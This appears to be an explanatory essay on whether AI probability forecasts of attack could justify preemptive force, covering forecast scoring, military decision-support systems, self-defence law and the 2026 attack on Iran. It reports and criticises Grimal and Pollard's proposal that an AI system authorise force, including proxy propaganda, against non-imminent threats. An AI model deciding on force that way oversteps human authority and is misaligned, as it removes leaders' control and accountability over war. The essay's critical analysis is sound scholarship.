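# Should AI systems give probabilistic forecasts that can justify preemptive force?

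## What probability forecasts and preemptive force are

A probability forecast states the chance that an event will happen by a given date, for example a 20% chance that one state invades another before the end of March. Preemptive force is force that a state uses against an attack it believes is about to happen. A government that strikes first cannot observe an attack that has not happened yet, so it acts on an expectation held with some degree of confidence, whether or not anyone expresses that confidence as a number. Machine-learning systems, which find patterns in past data and apply them to new cases, can now estimate the probability of an attack.

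### Preemption, prevention and detention

*Striking First* (2006), a study by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, sets out the usual distinction between preemptive and preventive attacks. An attack is preemptive if the attacker believes that the adversary is about to attack and that hitting first is better than being hit. The textbook case is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which began the Six-Day War. In a preventive attack, the danger is further off, but the attacker prefers to fight sooner rather than later, usually because it expects the enemy to grow stronger. Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility and the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 were both preventive.

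Preemptive force, unlike preventive force, requires an imminent attack. An attack is imminent when it is so close in time, or leaves so few alternatives, that defence is permitted before it lands. Lawyers disagree about how close it must be. Governments also do not always observe the distinction. The 2002 US National Security Strategy used "preemptive" for strikes against threats that were not yet imminent. The RAND study treats preemption and prevention as two ends of a continuum it calls anticipatory attack.

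The strategist Colin Gray argued for a sharp distinction between preemptive and preventive war in *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines* (2007). In preemption, the enemy has already decided on war. Preventive war is a war of choice, or "shooting on suspicion". This difference matters for forecasting because a decision already made is a fact that analysts can try to discover, whereas if the enemy has not decided, there may be nothing to discover. *Striking First* likewise separates uncertainty that comes from poor intelligence, which tends to dominate when a threat is imminent, from uncertainty about a future that is still open, which weighs more heavily in preventive cases. A satellite photograph can show whether bridging equipment has reached a river, but not what a government will want in four years. A forecaster can write "30%" in either case, but better data will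 mostly help with questions like the first.

The RAND study reduces the choice to strike first to two variables: how certain the enemy attack is if the state holds back, and how much the state would gain by striking first. As a simplified example, suppose an enemy attack would cause a state 100 units of harm, and striking first would cause it 20 whether or not an attack was coming. If the probability of attack is p, the expected harm from waiting is 100p, so striking first causes the state less expected harm whenever p is above 0.2. That 20% is the decision threshold, above which a decision maker acts.

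The threshold comes from the costs and owes nothing to the forecast. If the strike would cost 40, because it would drive away allies, the threshold rises to 40% while the forecast stays where it was. Israel faced something like this in October 1973, when by RAND's account it expected considerable military advantages from hitting Egypt first and held back because of the political price. (The sum leaves out law and the rights of the people under the bombs. It explains a term and is no rule for using force.)

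Preventive detention applies the same kind of reasoning to a person. It means holding someone for what officials expect them to do, rather than for a crime they have been convicted of. The state already has the person in its power, a judge can review the case, and officials who change their minds can release them, whereas a missile strike cannot be undone. Some cases are borderline. *Striking First* counts arresting the members of a terrorist cell before they can attack as a form of preemption, though if they are then convicted of conspiracy, the state is holding them for something they did.

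After a state launches a preemptive strike or detains someone, nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. If no attack comes, the strike or detention may have prevented it, or there may have been no attack to prevent. This makes it hard to learn from past decisions, because officials cannot check the forecasts they trusted enough to act on.

### Forecasts, alarms, scores and recommendations

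Suppose an armoured division moves towards a border. A probability forecast might put the chance of an invasion within 14 days at 20%. An alarm would show only whether an attack is expected, for example with a red light. A risk score might be 74 out of 100. A recommendation might be to destroy the division's fuel depots tonight. The same software could produce all four from the same data, and they are easy to confuse.

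An alarm goes off when the evidence passes a threshold that someone chose, and the commander who sees the alarm may not know who chose it or where they set it. Startmag, an Italian news outlet, gives an example from the Maven Smart System, a military data platform that NATO has adopted. If Russian units from an elite air assault division gathered near Estonia, the platform would quickly flag it. That alert would be useful, but it would not include an estimate of whether the units will cross the border.

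A risk score ranks cases. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes how Lavender, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza, gives each person a score based on phone and messaging records, social media connections and changes of address. Lavender then ranks people by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat and flags the highest for possible lethal action. A score of 74 can't be read as a 74% chance unless someone has checked how often people with that score turned out to be dangerous. "Poses a threat" also specifies no event or date, so it is unclear what would show the score to be wrong.

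A recommendation goes furthest because it includes an assessment of how bad the possible outcomes would be, which is part of the judgement that the decision threshold is supposed to leave to a human.

Weather services have long distinguished between such outputs. A working group of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) lists deterministic, probabilistic and worded forecasts as separate types and gives methods for checking each. Making similar distinctions would help here, since a claim that a system is "90% accurate" could refer to any of the four outputs and would mean something different for each.

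### How to tell a good forecast from a bad one

Meteorologists also supplied the most common measure. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau remarked that people had argued about how to verify weather forecasts for more than half a century, and the score that Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed now carries his name. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For n forecasts p and outcomes x:

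Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − x)²

Lower is better. Take three forecasts, of which only the first event happens:

| Forecast | Outcome | Difference | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

The squared differences add up to 0.0525, and dividing by three gives a score of 0.0175, which is very good. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25, and one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1. Because the differences are squared, confident mistakes raise the score sharply. If the third event had also happened, the score would have been 0.3175.

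A single score can't show whether a forecaster's problem is calibration or discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated chances and outcomes, so that events a forecaster puts at 20% happen about 20% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher chances to events that happen than to events that do not. Suppose a second forecaster gives each of the three events a one-in-three chance. One in three happens, so the calibration is perfect, but the forecasts are useless for telling the events apart. The score is 0.22. A third forecaster gives 0.55 to the event that happens and 0.45 to the two that do not. The discrimination is perfect, but the probabilities are much too close to 50%, and the score is 0.20. The two scores are nearly the same, although the second forecaster needs to improve discrimination and the third needs to improve calibration. For this reason, *Verification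 of probability and ensemble forecasts*, Wilson's lecture slides for Environment Canada, treats accuracy, reliability (the meteorologist's word for calibration) and discrimination as separate topics.

Whether ranking or calibration matters more depends on how the forecasts are used. An air force deciding where to send its one spare reconnaissance aircraft needs only the ranking. A government comparing a forecast with a threshold of 20% needs events forecast at 20% to happen about 20% of the time. Establishing that takes many forecasts with known outcomes, so three forecasts or one war are not enough.

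Alarms are judged by other measures, including the false alarm rate and precision. Suppose that 10 of 100 past military build-ups led to an attack. The base rate, meaning how often the event happens among all comparable cases, is 10%. A warning system flagged 20 of the build-ups, and 8 of those led to attacks. Its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flagged, 12 out of 90, or about 13%. Its precision is the share of flagged cases that led to attacks, 8 out of 20, or 40%. So a system with a false alarm rate of 13% can still be wrong in most of its alarms, and the share of wrong alarms rises as attacks become rarer.

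### From collected data to a decision

Satellites photograph the division near the border, antennas pick up its radio traffic, and perhaps an informant reports on its orders. Analysts or software then turn this material into a readable form, such as a count of tanks and field hospitals or a transcript of a call. Next, someone estimates what the adversary will do, and a probability forecast belongs at this step. A briefer condenses the estimate into a page or a few minutes of talk. A leader reads or hears it, weighs it against the consequences of acting and the alternatives, and decides.

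A decision-support system is software that informs or advises a human who makes the final decision. Such systems go back to the 1970s, when engineers wrote their rules by hand; newer ones learn from data. Wood and colleagues place them on the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop, US Air Force officer John Boyd's model of decision-making. In the observing and orienting phases, the software sorts raw intelligence and assembles a picture of the situation. In the deciding phase, it can generate and rank options, so it can be used at every step between the sensor and the leader.

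AI can cause different errors at different steps. At the processing step, the same authors describe an audio tool from the company Primer that, according to its marketing, filters music and non-Russian speech out of intercepted audio, then translates and summarises the rest. A poorly trained tool might flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. The analyst sees only the summary, and a forecasting model that takes the summary as input will start from the same mistake, however well calibrated it was on clean data. At the briefing step, a language model may draft the text and can change "20% within 14 days" to "a real possibility of invasion", omitting both the probability and the time frame.

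AI is used less often at the estimating step, or at least less publicly. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, cite reports that the consultancy Rhombus Power has tested machine learning for anticipating attacks, and that Silicon Valley contractors working with US special forces have tested a machine-learning tool for predicting attacks by the Taliban. They argue that AI already contributes indirectly to decisions about going to war, through intelligence collection and analysis, and that more direct use is coming, though they concede that this remains speculative. They also distinguish decision support, in which a human makes the final decision, from automated self-defence, in which a machine both works out a response and carries it out. A human using decision support may still face several machine-made estimates at once, since the United States alone has 18 intelligence organisations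 and each could run its own system.

### Where these systems are now

Most military decision-support systems were still in research and development in the spring of 2026, with some reaching the field, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a comparison of how US military cadets and the general public treat automated advice. Maven is the most visible exception. It began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to search drone footage for militant hideouts, and Palantir has since built it into a platform that combines radar, satellite images, intercepted communications and other sources. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reported in September that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October.

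NATO's version reached what the alliance calls full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026. It is cleared for NATO's classified network and can run AI models from different companies, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). About 550 people used it in exercises at the centre, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). The alliance's communications agency, NCIA, lists its purposes as intelligence fusion and targeting, battlespace awareness and planning, and faster decisions, but does not list estimating the probability of an attack.

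The case closest to this subject is the US and Israeli attack on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command had used Anthropic's language model Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulations of battle scenarios, hours after the US president had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Central Command declined to comment on which systems it used, according to The Algemeiner's *Israel and US Used Anthropic's Claude and CIA Intelligence in Timing Iran Strike* (2026). The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026) places the use in the lead-up to the strikes, while Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, places it during them. The Soufan Center infers that analysts probably reached Claude through Maven.

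The two governments presented the attack as preemptive self-defence, but these accounts do not report that software had predicted an Iranian attack. The term "intelligence assessments" could cover a forecast of Iranian intentions or summaries of intercepted calls. The use of AI to select targets is better documented. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how commanders could have Maven list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, rank them by importance and match each to a unit able to strike it.

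Selecting targets and forecasting an attack are different tasks. A targeting system deals with what is at a location and how to hit it, usually after leaders have chosen to fight. A forecast of attack concerns what an adversary will do by some date, and it bears on whether to fight at all. The two tasks are also prone to different errors. On the first day of the war, a US missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare reports a preliminary military finding that US maps had failed to show the site's conversion from part of a military base to civilian use, and adds that it is unclear whether AI played a role. Whatever the cause, the mistake was about what the building was, so even a perfect forecast of Iran's intentions would not have prevented it. Nor would accurate maps have shown whether Iran was about to attack.

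### Three separate questions

Researchers can test how accurate AI forecasts of attacks are by comparing them with outcomes and with the record of good human forecasters. Those forecasters include superforecasters, people whose forecasts ranked among the most accurate in repeated tournaments.

A Brier score measures how accurate forecasts are, but whether an accurate forecast could justify force is a legal and moral question. If a state used force whenever a perfectly calibrated forecast gave a 30% chance of attack, then in seven cases out of ten it would be using force against people who were not going to attack.

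Even someone who accepts that a good enough forecast could justify a strike can question whether an AI system should supply it. A system might match the best human forecasters on past questions and still be the wrong source for this forecast, because an adversary can feed it false data or because leaders may use it to shed responsibility for the decision, as Erskine and Miller fear. But a leader who refuses the system's forecast still has to decide, and will then rely on human estimates, which have errors of their own.

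## When an expected attack counts as imminent

States that claim a right to strike first usually limit it to imminent attacks, so a forecast's legal weight depends largely on what "imminent" means. The word does not appear in the UN Charter's article on self-defence. Lawyers trace the idea to a nineteenth-century dispute over a steamboat.

### The Caroline and the Charter

In 1837, rebels against British rule in Upper Canada held Navy Island, in the Niagara River, and American sympathisers brought them volunteers and supplies on a steamboat called the Caroline. On the night of 29 December, Canadian militiamen crossed the border, drove off the crew, set the boat on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls. One American died. Britain called the raid self-defence. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, answered that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming,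 and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It would also have to show that it had used no more force than that need required.

Lawyers now cite Webster's words, known as the Caroline test, as the standard for striking before an attack. The original case involved very little forecasting, since the boat was already supplying people who were fighting. Forecasting mattered more at the Nuremberg trials, where German defendants argued that Germany had invaded Norway to forestall an Allied landing. The judges applied Webster's test and rejected the argument, because Germany had not planned the invasion in response to an imminent landing.

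Article 2(4) of the 1945 UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force between states, but Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". On a narrow reading, "if an armed attack occurs" is a condition, so a state that has not suffered an armed attack has no right of self-defence, even if it has a perfect forecast of one. Some who hold this reading allow a state to intercept an attack that has begun but not yet landed, such as a missile in flight. On a broad reading, "inherent" refers to a customary right that is older than the Charter and includes the right to act against an imminent attack.

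Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, notes that several scholars accept the broad reading but that it remains disputed. Even if it is right, he would apply it only when the attack is unavoidable and so close that the state has no time to try anything else. He finds no right of self-defence against a merely possible attack, either in the text of Article 51 or in what states generally do and accept as law.

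The Security Council took a similar position when it unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* quotes the US explanation for joining the vote, which was that nobody had shown that Iraq had launched or was planning an attack, and that the capacity to harm another state was not enough.

### Looser tests

The philosopher Michael Walzer thought Webster's test too strict, because it would permit little more than a reflex. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argued that a state may strike first if a threat meets three conditions. The adversary must show a clear intent to injure. It must be preparing actively enough to make that intent a real danger. And waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, must greatly increase the risk. Walzer thought Israel faced such a threat in 1967.

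The probability of an attack does not necessarily reflect what the adversary now intends or is preparing to do. For example, a model might estimate a 30% chance of attack because three of ten similar crises ended in an attack. That estimate may be sensible, but it isn't based on any evidence that this government intends to attack.

After the attacks of September 2001, the US government loosened the idea of imminence much further. In its 2002 National Security Strategy, the main statement of the Bush doctrine, it noted that terrorists and states with hidden weapons would not mass armies at a border before attacking. It therefore called for adapting the concept of imminent threat, and for acting even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain. *The International Law Implications of Emerging Terminology for AI* (Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, 2025) lists "pre-emptive self-defence"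 among the terms that came into use through counterterrorism policy in this period.

The doctrine was a policy, and the government's lawyers were more cautious, even about the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the best-known preventive war of the period. As Just Security points out, the United States justified the invasion in law by claiming that Iraq had already materially breached a Security Council ceasefire resolution, not as preventive self-defence.

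Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed a compromise in 2012. Under his principles, which concern attacks by armed groups, a state considers all the circumstances when judging whether an attack is imminent. These include how immediate the threat is, how probable an attack is, whether it would continue a pattern of attacks, how much damage it would do, and whether the state is likely to get another chance to stop it with less harm to others. The British government adopted these factors in 2017.

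Under Bethlehem's principles, a state need not know where an attack will happen if it has a "reasonable and objective basis" for thinking that one is imminent. An article in the law journal JUSTICE connects this wording to terrorism, where attackers typically rely on being unpredictable. A probability forecast has a recognised place in this legal test, but it is one factor among several, and Bethlehem did not say how much weight each should carry.

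### What a forecast could establish

In these texts, "imminent" can mean that an attack is close in time, that it is very likely, or that the present is the last chance to stop it. An attack can meet one of these descriptions without meeting the others.

Whether an attack is imminent depends partly on how soon it is expected. A forecast of a 60% chance of attack within 72 hours bears directly on this, but a forecast over a longer period can mislead. If a system gives a 90% chance of attack within ten years, and the risk is the same every week, the chance in any particular week is about 0.4%. The attack is very likely to happen within the decade, but very unlikely to be close in any given week. Early warning can also weaken the case for force. A government that learns of an attack three months ahead has time to negotiate, reinforce its defences or go to the Security Council, so it can hardly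 claim to have had no moment for deliberation.

If imminence means high probability, a forecast is more directly relevant. A long record on comparable cases could show that a system's 90% forecasts are well calibrated, but not that a particular attack would happen, and some of the tradition requires near certainty. Roscini quotes Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, who allowed defensive war only when the danger is "immediate and certain, not when it is merely assumed". None of the legal texts above specifies a probability threshold, and philosophers disagree about how high it would have to be.

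The source of the probability matters too. One system might estimate a 90% chance of attack from intercepted orders, and another might reach the same figure from a regime's character and record. The two systems could have identical Brier scores over time. But the adversary has taken a step towards this attack only in the case of the intercepted orders, and Webster, Walzer and the Security Council all looked for such a step, though in different ways.

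The most recent of the three ideas is that of a last chance, which is also the hardest to forecast. *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (Deeks, Lubell and Murray, 2018) describes the view that a state may act in the "last feasible window of opportunity" before an attack, particularly a cyber attack or one with weapons of mass destruction. Other lawyers, including Kevin Jon Heller, deny that this is the law.

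To judge whether an expected attack is imminent, a state needs more than the probability of attack. Suppose that probability is 90% within a year, and that a strike today would have an 80% chance of preventing the attack. If a strike in six months would still have a 75% chance, the state can use those months for diplomacy and lose little. If the later strike would have only a 10% chance, the state would lose most of its ability to prevent the attack by force if it waited. The probability of attack is the same in both cases, so the state also needs to estimate how its own options will change and whether diplomacy might work.

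### Should better predictions change the law?

Deeks and colleagues expect governments to use machine learning in these judgements and see real benefits in it. A system could estimate how likely a troop movement is to turn into an attack, and how grave that attack would be. It could help leaders compare the damage from waiting when an attack is coming with the damage from striking when none is. Health officials routinely make such comparisons, but Deeks and colleagues doubt that officials deciding on war do. A system might also show that a measure short of force would be enough, or that hitting a command centre would stop an attack more effectively than hitting a missile site.

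They also acknowledge the difficulties. Machine learning finds correlations, but states often appear ready to attack when they are not, as Iraq did when it moved troops towards Kuwait in the 1990s. Few armed attacks have occurred since 1945, and they differ so much that one may be a poor guide to the next. Each government would also choose training examples that suit its own view of the law, so a government more willing to use force would probably build a system more likely to recommend it. An enemy who knew about the system could plant false signs to provoke a war with a third country.

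Deeks and colleagues think a bare estimate of "90%" would be dangerous because officials might act on it without knowing where it came from. They want the system to show the evidence behind its estimate, such as satellite images of troops and stockpiles together with the adversary's behaviour in earlier crises. Deeks has since proposed a standard of care for such systems.

The comparison with health care seems too generous. Hospitals see thousands of patients, and doctors can find out what happened to many of those they did not treat. Governments see few crises, and after a strike they never learn whether the attack would have come. Showing the grounds for an estimate also has limited value, because a list of inputs does not show whether the system weighed them sensibly. But human analysts rely on the same few past cases, and enemies have always tried to deceive them. Scarce data is therefore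 a reason to distrust any confident estimate of attack, whether it comes from a person or an AI system.

Self-defence is lawful only if no peaceful alternative is reasonably available, and Roscini doubts that anyone can turn "reasonably" into computer code. A system could list the alternatives and estimate their chances of success. Even with more data, someone would still have to decide whether a 30% chance of success makes talks a reasonable alternative to bombing.

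Grimal and Pollard (2023), in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, go much further and would let an AI system authorise force against a grave threat that is not imminent. (*Jus ad bellum* is the law on when states may resort to force.) By "embodied" they mean that the AI is part of a robot, but their argument depends on the AI's predictions and hardly at all on its body. They object that under present law, a state that has to wait to be attacked may end up retaliating instead of defending itself.

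The obvious obstacle is that force must be a last resort. If a machine predicts in 2021 that an attack will come in 2029, there are eight years to try something else. Grimal and Pollard propose to assess necessity as of 2029 instead of 2021. The machine would calculate every move and countermove in between, as they suppose a chess engine does, and this might show that force would be the only option left by 2029. If acting before then would do less harm, the machine could do so.

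They say the machine must first identify a grave and credible threat that breaches Article 2(4), then aim only at military objectives, avoid excessive civilian harm, and take account of what would follow the war. Much of the action they have in mind is indirect, such as propaganda that leads an adversary's population to use force against its own government. They call this "self-defense by proxy". They call their position highly provocative, and accept that the law does not generally allow it and that today's machines could not do the job.

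Roscini's main objection is that this mistakes probability for certainty. Unlike a chess game, with its two players and small board, a dispute between states can have any number of participants and has no fixed list of moves. Errors also accumulate over a long prediction. If the path to war has eight steps, and the machine gives each a 95% chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of the whole path is about 66%. Chess engines are a poor model anyway, because even they search only part of the game and estimate the rest.

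Roscini also worries that the proposal would permit force against a state that has done nothing unlawful. The requirement of a threat in breach of Article 2(4) partly addresses this worry. But Grimal and Pollard also write of the machine identifying a "future threat", which leaves it unclear whether the adversary must already have made a threat.

Even a certain forecast would not be enough for Grimal and Pollard's proposal, because the machine would also have to find no way to prevent the attack except force. Roscini argues that a state that knew an attack would come in 2029 would still have to show that peaceful means could not avert it, which is harder to show the further off the attack is. A machine that could foresee eight years of moves should also be unusually good at finding a concession, alliance or air-defence system that would change the outcome.

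### When the prediction is wrong

*Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026), a symposium in the US Naval War College journal *International Law Studies*, considers whether it matters legally that a machine made the judgement, or made it badly. On one view it matters very little, because the rules on armed attack concern the scale and effects of the force and contain no test of how the state reached its decision. A strike is equally the state's act whether it was ordered on the advice of a machine or a general.

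It is harder to say whether a state breaches Article 2(4) when it uses force by mistake. Most commentators think a breach requires intentional force, and those who look more closely tend to require an intention to use force against the particular state that was hit. On that view, a state whose AI air-defence system mistakenly shot down a neutral country's aircraft might not be in breach. Buchan (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* that a state should answer for the force it causes, regardless of fault.

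One of Buchan's examples is the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which resulted from an outdated map. China called it a violation of international law "whether deliberate or not". Another is the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988 after mistaking it for an Iranian fighter. Iran argued that the act would have been just as unlawful if it were a genuine error. The embassy case is fairly weak support because, as Buchan concedes, China never cited the prohibition on force. His better argument is the practical one that requiring intention could let states escape responsibility for exactly the accidents that autonomous systems are likely to cause.

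A false forecast leads to a different kind of mistake. A government that bombs an airfield because it wrongly expects an attack intends to use force and hits the country it intended to hit. Its mistake is about whether force was necessary, so the legal result depends on the law of self-defence, on which authorities disagree. According to Roscini, the International Court of Justice has called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective", with no room for discretion. Bethlehem requires only a reasonable and objective basis.

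If governments launched 100 strikes, each based on a perfectly calibrated 90% forecast of an attack, about ten would hit states that were not going to attack. Those ten would be unlawful if necessity depends on the facts, however careful the governments were, but all 100 might be lawful if it depends on reasonable belief. Under the second standard, the people hit by the ten mistaken strikes would bear the harm caused by the uncertainty. *Algorithmic Predictions and Pre-emptive Violence*, an essay in the Journal of Digital War, raises the related worry that such predictions are always probabilistic, while a strike cannot be undone.

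AI forecasts could also restrain governments. Roscini argues that a state must use the information reasonably available to it, so better AI could raise the level of care that others expect. A government whose own forecast was a 10% chance of attack would struggle to show that it reasonably believed an attack was imminent.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, Leys (2020) considers mistaken self-defence by weapons that can fire without a human order. The dangers he identifies include false positives, deliberate deception and rival algorithms that set each other off, as trading programs can in a stock-market crash. He names another danger after the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought in 1815, two weeks after their governments had signed a peace treaty. A standard of reasonable belief is awkward to apply to autonomous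 weapons, because there may be no person who believed an attack was coming.

Kleczkowska (2023), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence*, sees no legal ground for excluding autonomous weapons in advance. Whether their use is lawful would depend on how people programmed them and whether people activated them in the right circumstances, so a court would have somebody to question. But programmers would have to decide beforehand what counts as an imminent attack, without knowing what alternatives will exist when the weapon is used. For cyber attacks, which can move too fast for human review, Deeks and colleagues sensibly suggest that the machine do only what is needed to halt the attack and leave any further response to people.

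### The 2026 war against Iran

On 10 March 2026, ten days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, the US ambassador to the United Nations sent the Security Council a letter justifying the attack legally. McBrien (2026) quotes from the letter in *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on 'Operation Epic Fury' to UNSC*. The United States claimed to be acting in its own defence and in the "collective self-defense" of Israel. It said that an armed conflict already existed, in which Iran was waging a religious war of annihilation against Israel, and accused Iran of hiding behind Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis. It also argued that any judgement of imminence must account for decades of Iranian conduct, and that peaceful measures had failed.

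If the claim that a conflict already exists is correct, the state would not need to show that a new attack is imminent. Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli scholar of the law of war, held that a state fighting in self-defence may continue until its enemy is no longer an effective military menace. Under a more moderate version, which Roscini describes as generally accepted, a state that has suffered one attack in a continuing campaign may use force to prevent the next.

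In Just Security, a writer who had helped to draft such letters replies that the existence of an armed conflict does not settle whether a state may lawfully resort to force. There was also no fighting between the two countries immediately before 28 February. The US government had announced a ceasefire after its strikes of June 2025, and it separately notified Congress and the Security Council of the new operation. The writer also criticizes the letter for identifying no armed attack by Iran on Israel and for not explaining why attacks by armed groups should count as Iran's own. These replies are strong, particularly the one about the ceasefire.

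Iran's record of hostility since 1979 may be a good reason to raise the estimated chance of an Iranian attack. But it raises the estimate for every week since then, so it can't show that an attack was any closer at the end of February 2026.

Israel also called the attack preemptive. An article in JUSTICE defends Israel's right to act against an Iranian nuclear weapon on grounds of both timing and probability. It argues that Israel was entitled to conclude both that Iran would launch a nuclear missile as soon as it had one and that such an attack was highly likely, because Iran's leaders meant what they said. The damage could have far exceeded that at Hiroshima.

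Both conclusions assume that Iran has a weapon. If there is a 10% chance that Iran would acquire one within the year, and a 90% chance that it would then use it, the chance of a nuclear attack that year is 9%. A defender of Israel can answer that 9% is intolerable when a city is at stake, and that it is too late to act once the weapon exists. This is a serious argument about the last chance to act, so it depends on how soon Iran could have had a weapon and whether anything else could have stopped it.

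On those points, the public evidence for February 2026 supports the critics. Just Security notes that Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, had said shortly before the war that Iran was not enriching uranium. Omani mediators expected technical talks to continue the following week. The director of the US National Counterterrorism Center resigned in March and wrote that Iran had posed no imminent threat. The attack was reportedly timed around an opportunity to kill Iran's Supreme Leader. That might have been the best day to attack, but it was not necessarily the last day on which Israel or the United States could defend itself.

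On 2 March, Rubio argued instead that Washington had believed Israel was about to attack Iran and that Iran would immediately retaliate against US forces. He said "we were not going to sit there and absorb a blow". President Trump contradicted this within hours, but Rubio had reportedly told congressional leaders much the same before the war. Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* calls this double preemption, because the United States would be forestalling Iran's retaliation for an Israeli attack that had not happened either.

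The probability of the attack Rubio described is the product of two probabilities. If there were a 0.8 chance that Israel would strike and, if it did, a 0.7 chance that Iran would then hit US bases, the chance of both would be 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. (These numbers are illustrative and leave out the chance of an Iranian attack without an Israeli strike.) Each step is likely, but the two together are only slightly more likely than not. Just Security doubts for this reason alone that the law should recognise double preemption, since the law is reluctant to accept even one layer of uncertainty.

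The larger problem is that the United States could change the 0.8. It was Israel's main arms supplier, and the two governments had planned the attack together for months. The result depends heavily on what Washington did:

| US policy | Chance that Israel strikes | Chance that Iran then hits US bases | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves Israel to decide | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Presses Israel to hold off | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
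| Commits to a joint attack | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

If pressure on Israel would have cut the probability of an attack from 0.56 to 0.14, then the United States had an alternative to bombing Iran, and its use of force fails the test of necessity. A joint plan raises the probability to 0.70, so Rubio's argument would grow stronger as the United States did more to bring about the attack.

A defender could reply that the United States had less influence over Israel than critics suppose. If so, the United States could not have changed the 0.8 probability, and Rubio's claim would deserve more attention. Just Security allows that a state with no part in the first attack might in theory be justified in acting against the expected retaliation, at least if that attack was lawful and the information was credible. But the United States was a partner in this attack. A well-calibrated forecasting system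 given the joint plan would have correctly put the chance of an Israeli strike close to 1, but the United States could still have called off its part in the plan and pressed Israel to do the same.

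## Moral arguments about how probable an attack must be

International law sets no minimum probability of attack before a state may strike first, but some moral arguments do. The simplest compares the likely number of deaths if the state strikes first with the likely number if it waits.

### Counting expected deaths

Suppose an attack would kill L people and its probability is p. If the state waits, the expected number of deaths is pL. A first strike would kill S people whether or not an attack was coming, and would prevent a share r of the attack's harm, so the expected number of deaths is S + p(1 − r)L. Striking first leads to fewer deaths on average when

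S + p(1 − r)L < pL

which simplifies to

p > S / (rL)

The earlier example, with its 20% threshold, included only the striking state's losses. This formula includes deaths on both sides and allows for a strike that only partly works.

If the attack would kill 10,000 people, and the strike would kill 2,000 and prevent half of the attack's deaths, the threshold probability is 2,000 / (0.5 × 10,000), or 0.4. At a 30% chance of attack, the expected death toll is 3,000 from waiting and 3,500 from striking. At 50%, it is 5,000 from waiting and 4,500 from striking.

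Many people reject the formula's assumption that killing a person is no worse than failing to save one. In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar describes it as a central idea of duty-based ethics that our duties not to harm others are more demanding than our duties to aid them. If killing counts three times as heavily as failing to save, the threshold becomes 3 × 0.4, or 1.2. No probability is higher than 1, so even a certain forecast could not justify this strike. The same is true for any weight of 2.5 or more.

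A system that forecasts attacks supplies only p. The government must also predict how many people its strike would kill and how well it would work, and governments tend to be bad at this. Renic (2026) observes in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* that people have overestimated their chances of victory and underestimated the cost for as long as they have fought wars. If the strike in the example would really kill 3,000 people and prevent only 40% of the harm, the threshold is 0.75. A government that misjudged its strike and acted on a perfectly calibrated forecast of 60% would, on average, cause more deaths than it prevented.

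| Case | L | S | r | Weight on killing | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Killing counts three times as heavily | 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Strike is deadlier and works less well | 10,000 | 3,000 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Attack is far deadlier | 400,000 | 2,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.01 |

### The one percent doctrine

The last row roughly matches what Dick Cheney feared as US Vice President after September 2001, that terrorists would acquire a weapon of mass destruction. He thought that if there was even a 1% chance that al-Qaeda was getting Pakistani help with such a weapon, the United States had to respond as though the help were certain. *Just Strike* (Huntsman, 2018), a master's thesis by a US Air Force major, takes this account from the journalist Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006).

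A 1% chance of attack is enough only if rL is at least 100 times S. If the response would prevent half the harm, the attack has to be at least 200 times as deadly as the response. A nuclear explosion in a large city might be that much worse than a strike that kills 2,000 people. But if the response is a war that kills 100,000, the attack would have to kill 20 million, or 60 million if killing counts three times as heavily.

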